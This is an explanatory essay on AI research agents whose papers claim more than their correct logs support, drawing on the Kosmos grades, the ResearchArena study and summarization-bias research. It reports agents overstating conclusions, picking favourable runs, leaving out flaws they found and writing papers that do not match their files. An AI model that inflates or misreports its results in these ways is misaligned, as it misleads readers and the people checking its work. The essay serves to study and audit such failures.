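# Overreaching conclusions from correct results in research done by AI agents

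## What a correct log can and cannot show about a written claim

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results with little or no human help. Most consist of a large language model with tools such as a code editor, a computer to run the code and a search engine for papers. Sakana AI's The AI Scientist was an early one that produced whole manuscripts. Newer agents work for hours and produce a paper and a directory of files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to fifteen recent scientific articles. The median run took 1.3 hours for the fastest agent and 19.5 hours for the slowest.

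A paper by an AI agent can claim more than its experiments show, even when the experiments ran and every number in its tables matches the logs. This is overreach, meaning a claim that goes beyond what correct artifacts support. Here, a claim is a sentence in the write-up about what the experiments show, and artifacts are whatever a run leaves behind, such as code, configuration, logs, result files and checkpoints (saved copies of a model).

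### From code to sentence

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that most research agents share. A planning step breaks the goal into sub-tasks. An execution loop writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. A synthesis step then turns logs, plots and retrieved papers into a narrative, and in many systems a reviewer agent criticises the draft. The reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it tends to check the draft for internal consistency and miss mistakes made in earlier steps.

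In an invented example, someone asks an agent to improve a small image classifier. The agent adds a term to the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) that penalises overconfident predictions. It trains the classifier once with the term and once without, and tests both versions on one dataset. The log shows 81.2% accuracy with the term and 80.1% without it.

The agent runs the code, logs the result, copies it into a table and then writes a sentence about it. A program could in principle check every step up to the table: that this version of the code ran, that it printed 81.2, and that the table has 81.2 in the right cell. But when the agent writes that the new term "improves accuracy", it is making an inference that isn't recorded in any file in the directory.

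### What provenance records

Provenance is the record of which code, data and run produced a given number. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a general vocabulary for such records, with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over time and acts on entities, as a training run does. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility, so the term is broader than "research agent". Relations such as *used*, *wasGeneratedBy* and *wasDerivedFrom* connect them.

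In the example, the training run *used* the script and the dataset, the log *wasGeneratedBy* the run, the table *wasDerivedFrom* the log, and the paper *wasDerivedFrom* the table. Anyone who doubts the 81.2 can trace it through these links to the exact code and settings. This is very useful, and many papers by humans don't make it possible.

But a claim can derive from a result that does not support it. Derivation requires some influence, and PROV leaves it to others to determine when that has occurred. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but the picture does not derive from it. Even when there is influence, the claim may be wrong. An agent could read a table and write either that the new term helps or that it hurts, and both sentences would derive from the table.

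*Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) explains that a "valid" PROV record describes a consistent history, and that the term is closer to "consistency" in logic than to logical validity. Checking a record's validity would therefore detect a program reading a file before the file exists, but not an absurd conclusion drawn from a sound experiment.

### Why complete logs leave the conclusion open

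Rasheed and colleagues make the same complaint about everyday tools for tracking experiments, such as MLflow and DVC, which record what ran but not why a claim is correct. Their example is a project by The AI Scientist that was meant to reduce the computation needed for training while maintaining accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the number of arithmetic operations, by 23%, and the running time, by 18%. The manuscript still presented this as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. The claim required no invented numbers, and the measurements that contradicted it were available all along. Independent evaluators spent hours reading code and logs by hand to find the contradiction.

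Some practitioners reply that timestamped logs are easy to keep and give enough traceability. They have a point, since the logs in the efficiency case were enough for experts with hours to spare. But those logs did not connect the word "efficiency" to the cost figures. Rasheed and colleagues would add that connection with a graph that links each claim to the evidence for and against it. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*. They would store each claim as a separate object, with a pointer to the file and field it rests on and a verdict from whoever checked it. They deliberately distinguish derivation from support, because a sentence may come from an earlier draft while the data it cites fail to back it up.

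Either scheme would make the claim about 81.2 against 80.1 much easier to find and check, but someone would still have to decide whether "supports" is the right label for the link between the log and the sentence. Yin and colleagues also concede that a trace can accurately record the results of a biased benchmark.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the missing piece into a formula:

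M(F) ∧ A → I

A log can supply the measured scores of a set of models, but not the extra assumptions needed to draw an inference from those scores. Even the modest inference that a model would score about as well on new data from the same source rests on assumptions about the test data. It holds if the data played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough, though weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes sufficient. For broader inferences, Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a four-step routine from psychological testing: state the intended inference, list the conditions under which it holds, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. An agent can keep perfect logs without carrying out the last step.

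### Three questions of validity

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing the seed changes the score somewhat, so a gap of 1.1 points between two single runs may be due to chance. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls this a matter of statistical validity, meaning whether an estimate from a finite, noisy sample is reliable. Even if the gap is real, three questions remain.

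Internal validity is whether the method caused the difference in scores. The baseline is the existing method that the new one is compared with, here the classifier without the extra term. A confound is something other than the method that differs between the two and also affects the score. König and colleagues give the example of newer language models, which need far less computing power than older ones to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain that, but over the same years training data also changed and became more similar to the benchmarks. One way to separate such causes is an ablation, which means removing one component and rerunning the experiment with everything else unchanged.

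External validity is whether a result holds outside the setting where it was tested. An effect can be real on one dataset or in a small model but disappear on another dataset or at a larger scale. König and colleagues stress that only further experiments at the larger scale can show whether a finding from a small model carries over.

Construct validity is whether the metric measures what the claim names. The efficiency manuscript lacked it because it claimed efficiency but measured accuracy. This failure is the easiest to miss, since swapping one noun for another in an abstract changes nothing in the code or the table.

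### Five sentences about one log

Here are five things the agent might write about its 81.2 and 80.1, in order of reach, with what each would need.

1. *With seed 0, the classifier scored 81.2% on this test set with the new term and 80.1% without it.* This needs nothing beyond the artifacts. Provenance settles it.
2. *On this dataset, training with the new term gives higher accuracy than training without it.* The subject is now a recipe and no longer two particular runs. The agent needs several seeds on each side, a full count of the runs it made, and a test set big enough for 1.1 points to mean something. On 1,000 images the gap is eleven images.
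3. *The new term raises accuracy on this dataset because it curbs overconfidence.* Both sides now need equal tuning and equal training time, the baseline has to work properly, and an ablation has to isolate the term. "Because" costs extra: the agent should measure overconfidence itself, and ideally curb it in some other way to see whether accuracy rises again.
4. *The new term improves image classifiers.* This takes other datasets, other network designs and other sizes of model, enough of them to stand in for image classifiers at large.
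5. *The new term makes image classifiers more reliable.* Accuracy on ordinary test images does not measure reliability. The agent would have to say what it means by the word, then test for that, perhaps with blurred or unfamiliar images, and across the same range of classifiers.

It is fine to report a small result as two scores, but the scores alone make a weak headline claim (the main conclusion, usually in the title or abstract). That is presumably why writers tend to put "more reliable" in the abstract instead.

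Conferences already ask human authors for much of the evidence on this list. In its paper checklist, NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, asks authors to make claims that match their results and reflect how far those results should generalise. Authors should reflect on the scope of their claims if they tested on few datasets or with few runs, say which sources of variation their error bars capture, provide scripts for the baselines as well as the new method, and disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, for instance on failed runs. A caveat in an appendix does not narrow the headline claim, and NeurIPS also asks authors to put important assumptions and limitations in the abstract and introduction.

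### Five gaps between artifacts and claims

The same two numbers can sit underneath quite different faults.

The simplest is a gap of scope. The agent tested one dataset with one seed and wrote about image classifiers in general.

The agent may instead have tried twenty seeds and reported only the one on which the new term did best, which is selection among runs. The log behind the 81.2 is real, but the paper leaves out the other nineteen logs.

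In a gap of comparison, the baseline's score of 80.1 is not a fair point of comparison. The classifier with the new term may have trained for fifty passes through the data and the baseline for only ten, which confounds the comparison. Or a bug may have kept the baseline from loading its starting weights, in which case the new method has beaten a broken program.

The paper describes a penalty on overconfident predictions, but the code softens the training labels, which is a different technique. The 81.2 score is real, but it came from softening the labels, so a reader who implements the penalty may get a different result.

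Last, the written claim may omit a flaw that the agent found. For example, the agent may notice halfway through its work that some test images also appear in the training data. It records this in its working notes and carries on, but doesn't mention it in the abstract.

Whether a reviewer can catch these problems depends on what they can see. In manuscript-only review, the reviewer sees only the paper, while in artifact-aware review they can also inspect the code, logs and result files. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the claims are well supported and whether the authors are honest about the weaknesses of their work, but it does not require authors to release code. From the manuscript alone, a careful reader can catch an overbroad scope if the paper describes the experiment truthfully, and may catch unequal training times if the paper lists them. Softened labels are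 visible only in the code, and unreported runs are visible in the result files if the agent kept them. If the agent deleted those files, or mentioned a flaw only in its reasoning, the reviewer needs the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's run, including its reasoning, tool calls and files.

These problems predate AI agents. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized papers by human researchers for presenting speculation as explanation and for proposing many changes at once without the ablations to show which one mattered. They cited work by Melis and colleagues, who showed that a series of published gains credited to new network designs came from better tuning. With equal tuning, a design barely changed since 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt also objected to a claim of "dermatologist-level" skin cancer classification,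 because the classifier did well only on test images of the same kind as its training images, while dermatologists have to handle whatever cases come in. They admitted to some of these habits themselves. The *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* found that repeat runs were also scarce. Studies typically reported four results per model and task, and only about half used a different seed for each experiment.

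### Fabrication and intent

An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* on research integrity. To check for fabrication, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Only a minority had no source at all, although commentators on results like this tend to speak of fabrication.

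Simply searching the result files for a number is nearly useless as a test of a written claim. In one agent's files, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times, and the closest match to the paper's claim was a configuration setting. So Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to that number in the result files. It repeats the comparison for up to ten slightly altered values, and certifies the original only if its match is close enough and better than all the others. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. Most of the claims it did not certify were also traceable.

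Unlike a claim that relies on invented or misattributed numbers, an overreaching claim can cite numbers that all trace correctly to the log. A good checker should certify 81.2 and 80.1 even when the sentence containing them overreaches by concluding that image classifiers have become more reliable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues state clearly that certification shows that the recorded artifacts support a number, not that the experiment is sound.

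They do not treat a value labelled "not found" as fabricated, because the agent may have computed it and never saved it. Reviewers should be equally careful about inferring intent from an overreaching claim. Whether a claim follows from the evidence does not depend on why the agent wrote it, so a reviewer can strike an unsupported sentence without establishing intent. A careless agent, an agent with a habit of writing confident abstracts and an agent trying to mislead its reader could all write "more reliable" from the same log, and the claim would be equally unsupported each time. Intent does matter when deciding how far to trust the agent's next paper, but it is hard to establish even from a trajectory, because a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

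## Interpretation is less accurate than analysis: the Kosmos reports

Kosmos is a research agent that links each statement in its reports to code or to a paper, which is close to what advocates of provenance ask for. Edison Scientific, a spinout of the research organisation FutureHouse, released it in November 2025. Before the release, scientists graded a sample of its statements and found that those interpreting results were much less accurate than those reporting them.

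### From dataset to report

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, such as finding metabolic changes that might explain why cooling protects the brains of mice. According to its technical report (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025), the system then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, split between an agent that analyses data and one that searches the literature. It adds summaries of their output to a shared record, the "world model", which it uses to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

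At the end of a run, Kosmos writes three or four reports. Each statement cites either a publication or a Jupyter notebook, which contains code and its output. In Edison's launch announcement, also titled *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) promise that users can trace every conclusion to the lines of code or passages "that inspired it", and say this makes the reports "fully auditable at all times". "Inspired" is accurate, but code or a passage can inspire a conclusion without supporting it.

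### How scientists graded the statements

Mitchener and colleagues extracted 102 statements from three reports they considered representative, and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, literature, or interpretation. Expert scientists marked each statement as supported or refuted. The experts could read the report for context but had to ignore its links, so they never saw Kosmos's code or citations.

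| Kind of statement | What the grader did | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Redid the analysis on the same dataset | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether it followed from the stated results | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

Mitchener and colleagues give only percentages for each kind, but no other counts fit a total of 102.

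Graders judging interpretations received a summary of the relevant results and were told to assume it was correct and do no analysis of their own. Coding errors therefore can't explain the eight failures. The instruction may have raised Kosmos's score, since a sensible inference from a miscalculated correlation would pass.

Rodriques and Hinks overreach slightly when they write in the Kosmos announcement that "79.4% of its conclusions are accurate". The number is correct for all the graded statements, but more than half of those came from data analysis. One of these was that a correlation between two metabolites fell from 0.910 to 0.744 after controlling for a third, which few readers would call a conclusion. Of the statements that most resemble conclusions, 57.9% were accurate.

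The average also doesn't show where the errors in a report fall. Each Kosmos discovery narrative is built from about 25 claims. If the sample is typical, four or five of those are interpretations, and about two of the interpretations are inaccurate. Readers probably remember the interpretations most, because a narrative's main point is usually an interpretation.

### What a link to a notebook can settle

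One of the failed data-analysis statements concerned mice that the experimenters had kept warm. Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between the share of polyunsaturated fats in one class of membrane lipids and the level of carnosine, a small molecule. The grader found only a weak correlation that was not statistically significant, and suspected that the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice. A link to the notebook is very useful for catching this kind of error, because a reader can rerun the analysis and look for swapped values without knowing what carnosine does. Links to papers help similarly, since the reader can check whether the cited passage contains the claim.

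Kosmos also compared the same lipids between groups. The polyunsaturated share averaged 0.3100 in cooled mice and 0.2999 in warm ones, a statistically significant difference. Kosmos inferred from this "modest yet coherent shift" that the brain remodels its membranes as an adaptation to cold, which could help preserve their function. The grader rejected the inference. The control mice's average of 0.3063 was between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, and a change of one percentage point might be too small to help preserve membrane function.

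Here a reader could use the notebook to confirm both averages, but not to judge the inference. For that, the reader would also need to know how large a change in lipids it takes to affect a membrane and whether other changes might cancel it out, and the notebook includes neither. The grader acknowledged that the interpretation might hold if particular lipids were found to be increasing. "Refuted" here means that the evidence did not support the claim, which may still be true.

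A similar problem affects one of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues showcase. Kosmos concluded that cooled brains recycle nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making new ones. Its evidence was that levels of the finished products did not track levels of the raw materials for new synthesis. But as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, the dataset cannot rule out new synthesis, because it contained levels at a single moment, not rates of production. This limitation would remain even if every correlation in the notebook were exact.

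The Kosmos paper suggests that the low score for interpretation comes from a tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. That explanation fits the lipid case fairly well. It fits the nucleotide case less well, because there Kosmos treated the absence of a strong correlation as evidence against a whole pathway. The graders complained more simply that Kosmos tends to make "excessively strong claims".

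### How far to trust the 57.9%

With only nineteen interpretations, a standard 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%. If interpretations and data-analysis statements were equally accurate, a gap at least as wide as the observed one would occur in about one sample in fifty. For interpretations and literature statements, the figure is about one in ten. These calculations treat the statements as independent, but the statements come from only three reports and often concern the same experiment, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

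Edison's staff also took part in most steps of the evaluation. They chose the three reports, at least one of which came from a showcased run. The graders' instructions describe the statements as a random sample, so biased selection within a report is less of a concern. When a grader answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it or supplied more information and asked for a definite verdict. The abstract calls the graders independent, but the contributions statement lists several co-authors, including an Edison employee, among those who evaluated Kosmos's output. It doesn't specify who graded the 102 statements.

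These are reasons to be cautious about the 79.4% figure. They give less reason to doubt that interpretation is less accurate than analysis, since Edison had nothing to gain from a low score for interpretation. But the three kinds of statement were tested differently, and graders may be stricter about an argument than about a number they can roughly reproduce.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, later independently tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had drawn from public data in radiation biology. They compared the genes it named with thousands of randomly chosen ones, and judged one hypothesis unsupported, one mixed and one uncertain.

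The unsupported hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would show a stronger response to radiation from p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell lines the correlation was weakly negative, and 76% of random gene sets produced one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, which goes too far. With only four cell lines, even a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, arises by chance one time in twelve. The data could therefore neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis, and Kosmos should not have presented the link as a discovery.

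The uncertain finding was a set of 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. The set ranked patients better than about 98% of random gene sets did, but the size of its effect on risk was ordinary.

In the mixed case, Kosmos had named two genes as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One did no better than chance. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the response across 16 cell lines, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a clear success, but they acknowledge that they tested it on the same data in which Kosmos had found it. A search through thousands of genes will tend to find one of the strongest correlations even if that correlation is due to chance, so CDO1 still needs a test on fresh data. A test of auditors, described later with the ARIS pipeline, also uses Kosmos claims.

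### Broadening a conclusion by rewording it

An interpretation can be wrong because the agent misjudged the evidence or because it stated a reasonable judgement too broadly. The Kosmos grades don't distinguish between these errors. Summarising a finished paper comes closer to isolating the second, because the authors have already drawn the conclusion and the model only has to restate it.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 such summaries from ten language models. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, plus 100 full medical articles. Two coders then looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in the originals and the summaries:

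- a generic, which describes a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where a past-tense sentence would have covered only the people studied
- a recommendation to act, where a description would have stopped at the finding

A text counted as "generalized" if it contained at least one of these.

One of the abstracts reported that, among women who had had gestational diabetes, each additional favourable lifestyle or health factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote in its summary that "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes" for such women. The summary contains no wrong numbers, but its change from past to present tense extends the claim from the women in the study to any woman with that history. Replacing "was associated with" with "lowers"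 also turns a correlation into a cause.

In the invented image classifier example, the equivalent is a small change in wording, from "scored 81.2% with the new term and 80.1% without it" to "the new term improves accuracy".

Across all ten models, the odds that a summary of an abstract contained a generalized conclusion were twice those for the abstract itself. Summaries from six models differed significantly from the originals, but those from the three Claude models did not. Given a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo changed results from past to present tense, which broadens them, in 41 of 200 summaries and from present to past in 8. Claude 2 made the first change in 10 summaries and the second in 13.

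Specialists writing for *NEJM Journal Watch* had summarised the same full articles as the models, so Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models with people. The specialists did not generalize significantly more than the articles did. The models' odds of generalizing were 4.85 times the specialists'.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. For LLaMA 3.3 70B the odds ratio against the original abstracts was about 39, and Peters and Chin-Yee describe its summaries as 39 times more likely to generalize. But with a plain request, the share of medical texts with a generalized conclusion rose from 20% in the abstracts to 89% in the summaries, a factor of about four and a half. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported the comparison with *Journal Watch* as a finding that chatbots were "five times more likely to oversimplify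 scientific findings than human experts". This treats odds as likelihood and extends the result from one journal's specialists to experts in general.

### Asking for accuracy made it worse

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. One simply requested a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. For the 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 already contained a generalized conclusion, four of the newer models gave these results:

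| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Over the whole dataset, asking models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, while the step-by-step prompt made no significant difference. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds by 76%.

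They also suggest that training on people's ratings of a model's answers may encourage broad claims, because raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers. This is plausible, but the study compared finished models, so it could not show that training was a cause.

The study measured whether summaries were faithful to the original, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so some of the broader sentences may well be true. Human authors often generalize too. By subtraction from the totals, 88 of the 100 abstracts from the non-medical journals already contained a generalized conclusion. The study also tested summaries of other people's papers, whereas a research agent writes up its own logs. The agent has no cautious sentence from a human author to copy, which might make the broadening worse, but this experiment didn't test that.

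Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate conclusions instead of writing them. They took 18 findings from psychology and medicine and wrote each one three ways: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might". The two models, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated how widely the findings applied and how credible they were. Laypeople rated generics as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. Before the study, Peters and colleagues predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings.

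The journal version of *Generics in science communication* raises the possibility that models overuse generics in summaries because they overrate how credible generics are. If so, a model reviewing another model's draft might also find a broad sentence more convincing than a careful one. Some high ratings are reasonable, though. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge, and some generics, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events," are supported by many studies. We also can't tell from the ratings whether ChatGPT-5 broadens summaries as much as ChatGPT-4o did.

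Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers have their systems report results in the past tense by default. This would be easy for a research agent, and it would change "improves accuracy" back to "gave higher accuracy in this experiment". It would not have stopped Kosmos from inferring an adaptation to cold from a difference of one percentage point in lipids, because that inference is no better supported in the past tense.

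## Papers resting on one seed or one dataset: the ResearchArena study

Kosmos analysed data that scientists had already collected. An agent that runs its own experiments also decides how much evidence to collect, and it can stop too early. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Cornell University measured how often this happens. They had three coding agents write 117 computer-science papers, inspected each paper alongside its files, and judged that 49.6% rested on too little experimental evidence.

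### How the agents worked and who reviewed them

The agents were Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running Moonshot AI's K2.5. All three companies have since released newer models, so the rates below describe agents of early 2026. Each agent worked on each of 13 topics three times. The Cornell paper calls the topics "seeds", but they are unrelated to random seeds. Five topics, such as compiler optimization, needed only ordinary processors. The other eight, such as computer vision, needed a graphics card (GPU), and the agent had one.

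ResearchArena is a deliberately minimal framework around the agents. Each agent received a topic and short guidelines, then came up with an idea, planned and ran experiments, and wrote the paper, reviewing its own work up to three times at each stage. The average paper cost about nine dollars.

Zhang and colleagues then reviewed every paper in three ways:

- For manuscript-only review they used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that returns comments and a score out of ten. Its scale imitates that of ICLR, another of the main machine-learning conferences.
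- For artifact-aware review, all three agents reviewed each paper with read-only access to its files, which made 351 reviews.
- Two of the study's authors jointly read each paper, its files and the automated reviews. They looked for problems of integrity and left novelty to the automated reviewers.

### Thin evidence behind clean files

An underpowered experiment is too small or narrow to settle the question it is used to answer. Zhang and colleagues applied the label to papers that used one small dataset where they expected several, one model size where they expected a range, or one seed for a comparison that depends on chance. They also included self-described pilot or feasibility studies with limited evidence, so the label covers papers with modest claims as well as overreaching ones.

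| Agent | Underpowered | Results and settings both mismatched | Either mismatched | Experiments planned per paper | Hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 25.6% | 31% | 72% | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| Codex | 41.0% | 5% | 13% | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Kimi Code | 82.1% | 77% | 100% | 13.2 | 4.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that 5% of Codex papers and 77% of Kimi Code papers did not match their artifacts. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, the web version of the study, shows that these figures count only papers in which the numbers differ from the result files and the methods or settings also differ from the code. The "either" column adds papers with just one of these faults, and by that count every Kimi Code paper had a mismatch.

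Of Codex's 39 papers, 16 were underpowered and five did not match their files. At least 11 of the underpowered papers therefore did match their files, and a reviewer who only compared tables with logs would have passed them.

Zhang and colleagues think Codex fabricates less partly because it attempts less. That is plausible, since an agent that runs fewer experiments has fewer failures to cover up, but the three agents differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. It also isn't clear that Codex attempts less than Claude Code. The difference of 16 papers against 10 could easily be chance, and whether a question calls for several datasets is a matter of judgement. Kimi Code's rate is far enough from the others that neither chance nor judgement would explain the difference.

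The agents' instructions may partly explain why the papers used so few seeds and datasets. The guidelines told agents to fix the random seed and use the same one for the new method and all baselines. If a plan looked too slow, they were to simplify it by using fewer seeds, smaller models or fewer datasets. The reviewers' guidelines, however, told reviewers to check whether the results came from several seeds, so an agent could lose marks for following its instructions. Fixing a seed is useful because it lets someone else rerun the program and get the same number, but it doesn't show whether the same method would win with another seed.

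### What one seed leaves open

In the invented image-classifier example, the version with the new term scored 81.2% and the baseline 80.1%, with one run each. Suppose that changing the seed makes the scores of either version vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Suppose also that the new term does nothing, so that both versions have the same average. Each run brings its own noise, and the variances add, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

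√(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 points.

A lead of 1.1 points is slightly less than one standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the useless term will lead by at least that much about one time in six. An agent that tried six useless ideas, once each, could expect one of them to look as good as this. (Rerunning a single idea and keeping the best score causes a similar problem, which comes up later with Epoch AI's InnovationEval.)

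With five seeds for each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(0.8²/5 + 0.8²/5) ≈ 0.51 points.

Two equal methods would now produce a lead of at least 1.1 points only about 1.5% of the time. A 95% interval for the true gain would run from about 0.1 to 2.1 points, so the agent could say that the term helps on this dataset, but not by how much. Even that claim is slightly too strong, because the agent would normally have to estimate the 0.8 from the same ten runs, and the interval would then extend just below zero. The agent would need about ten seeds per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.1 points.

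Running both versions on the same seeds, as the ResearchArena guidelines called for, reduces the error only if seeds that give one version better-than-usual results tend to do the same for the other.

### Why more seeds do not help with one dataset

All five seeds in the example use the same dataset. If the new term happens to suit that dataset, every seed will show the advantage, and averaging over seeds will not remove it.

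Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds, as above, and let τ be the standard deviation of the true gain from one dataset to the next. The agent tests both versions on *k* datasets with *n* seeds each. If those datasets are like random draws from the kind that the claim is about, the average gain estimates the gain for that whole kind with a standard error of

√(τ²/k + 2σ²/(kn)).

Adding seeds shrinks only the second term. Here is what happens if σ is 0.8 points and τ is 1.5 points, a value chosen for illustration:

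| Datasets | Seeds on each | Runs per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.71 |

For a claim about image classifiers in general, five runs spread over five datasets are better evidence than a hundred runs on one. An agent that uses a single dataset cannot estimate τ, because it has no other dataset's gain to compare. Its error bars leave out this larger source of uncertainty, yet they look more convincing as it adds seeds.

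The same argument applies to model sizes and network designs. Datasets also have to differ in relevant ways to count as separate evidence. For example, results on five collections of small photographs would be little evidence of how a method performs on X-rays.

### A narrow claim and a general one

An agent that runs a pilot study on one dataset overreaches only if it claims more than the pilot found. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe two papers that show the difference.

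Codex's paper *Do Corruption-Family Text Residuals Help Zero-Shot CLIP?* studies CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP does worse on damaged images, so Codex tested whether it would help to adjust the captions for the type of damage (noise, motion blur, fog or JPEG compression). CLIP scored the same with and without the adjustment: 75.00% on damaged images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 50.28% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more categories. Mixing up the types of damage at random made no difference either.

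Codex ran three seeds and reported a standard deviation of 0.00 points. It did no training, and the seed affected only its choice of how strongly to apply the adjustment. Two of the three seeds led to the same choice and identical scores. The low standard deviation is therefore no evidence that the result holds for other versions of CLIP or other kinds of image.

Codex listed the study's limits (one model, four types of damage, small images) and disclosed in the abstract that it had departed from its original plan by choosing the strength separately for each seed. Zhang and colleagues rightly object that the scope is "too narrow to support broad conclusions", though Codex drew few broad conclusions.

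Codex overreached once, in the last sentence of the abstract, where it concluded that "prompt-side corruption language" mostly captures generic degradation. Its controls tested only the adjustment. A simpler method, which just named the damage in the caption, beat plain CLIP by 0.59 points on CIFAR-100. Codex never tested that method with the damage names shuffled, so it could not tell whether naming the right type of damage caused the gain.

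Claude Code claimed much more in *The Algebra of Compiler Passes*, a study of 46 passes from LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. A pass is one of the rewriting steps a compiler uses to improve a program. Claude Code tested whether running a pass a second time changes the program again, and whether the order of two passes matters. Of its 87 test programs, 30 came from PolyBench, an established suite. The other 57 were written for the study and averaged 35 lines.

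In the abstract, Claude Code warns that its new way of ordering the passes may perform worse on established benchmark suites. But it calls its main findings "benchmark-composition-independent", meaning they don't depend on which programs it tested. It argues that these findings concern intrinsic properties of the passes.

The measurements depend on the programs by definition. Claude Code counted a pass as idempotent if running it a second time had no further effect on any of the 87 programs, and 42 passes met this test. An 88th program could remove passes from that group but not add any. Claude Code counted the order of two passes as mattering if it changed the result for more than half of 25 programs, which was the case for 10.1% of pairs. A different 25 programs would change that rate because, as Claude Code itself explains, many passes do nothing to most of the programs, so their order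 can't matter. Among pairs in which both passes changed at least one program, the rate was 23.4%.

Claude Code also gives a 95% interval of 79.7% to 96.6% for the share of idempotent passes. The interval treats the 46 passes as the sample, so it covers uncertainty about other passes but not about other programs. Error bars over seeds on a single dataset can mislead in the same way.

The results support part of the general claim. Three of the passes, applied in turn, cycled endlessly on all 30 PolyBench programs, and one example is enough to show that such cycles exist. Claude Code also reports consistent patterns in PolyBench and in its own programs, which is some evidence that the findings generalize. But it tested only one version of LLVM, and at the end of the paper it leaves other versions and other established suites to future work, which is hard to reconcile with the word "independent"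 in the abstract.

A careful reader could find all of this in the manuscript, but a further problem is visible only in the files. According to Zhang and colleagues, the artifacts supported just 20 of the 87 programs. The manuscript discloses that one experiment used 20 programs and another 25, but Claude Code reports other experiments on all 87. Fixing this mismatch would not justify the general claim.

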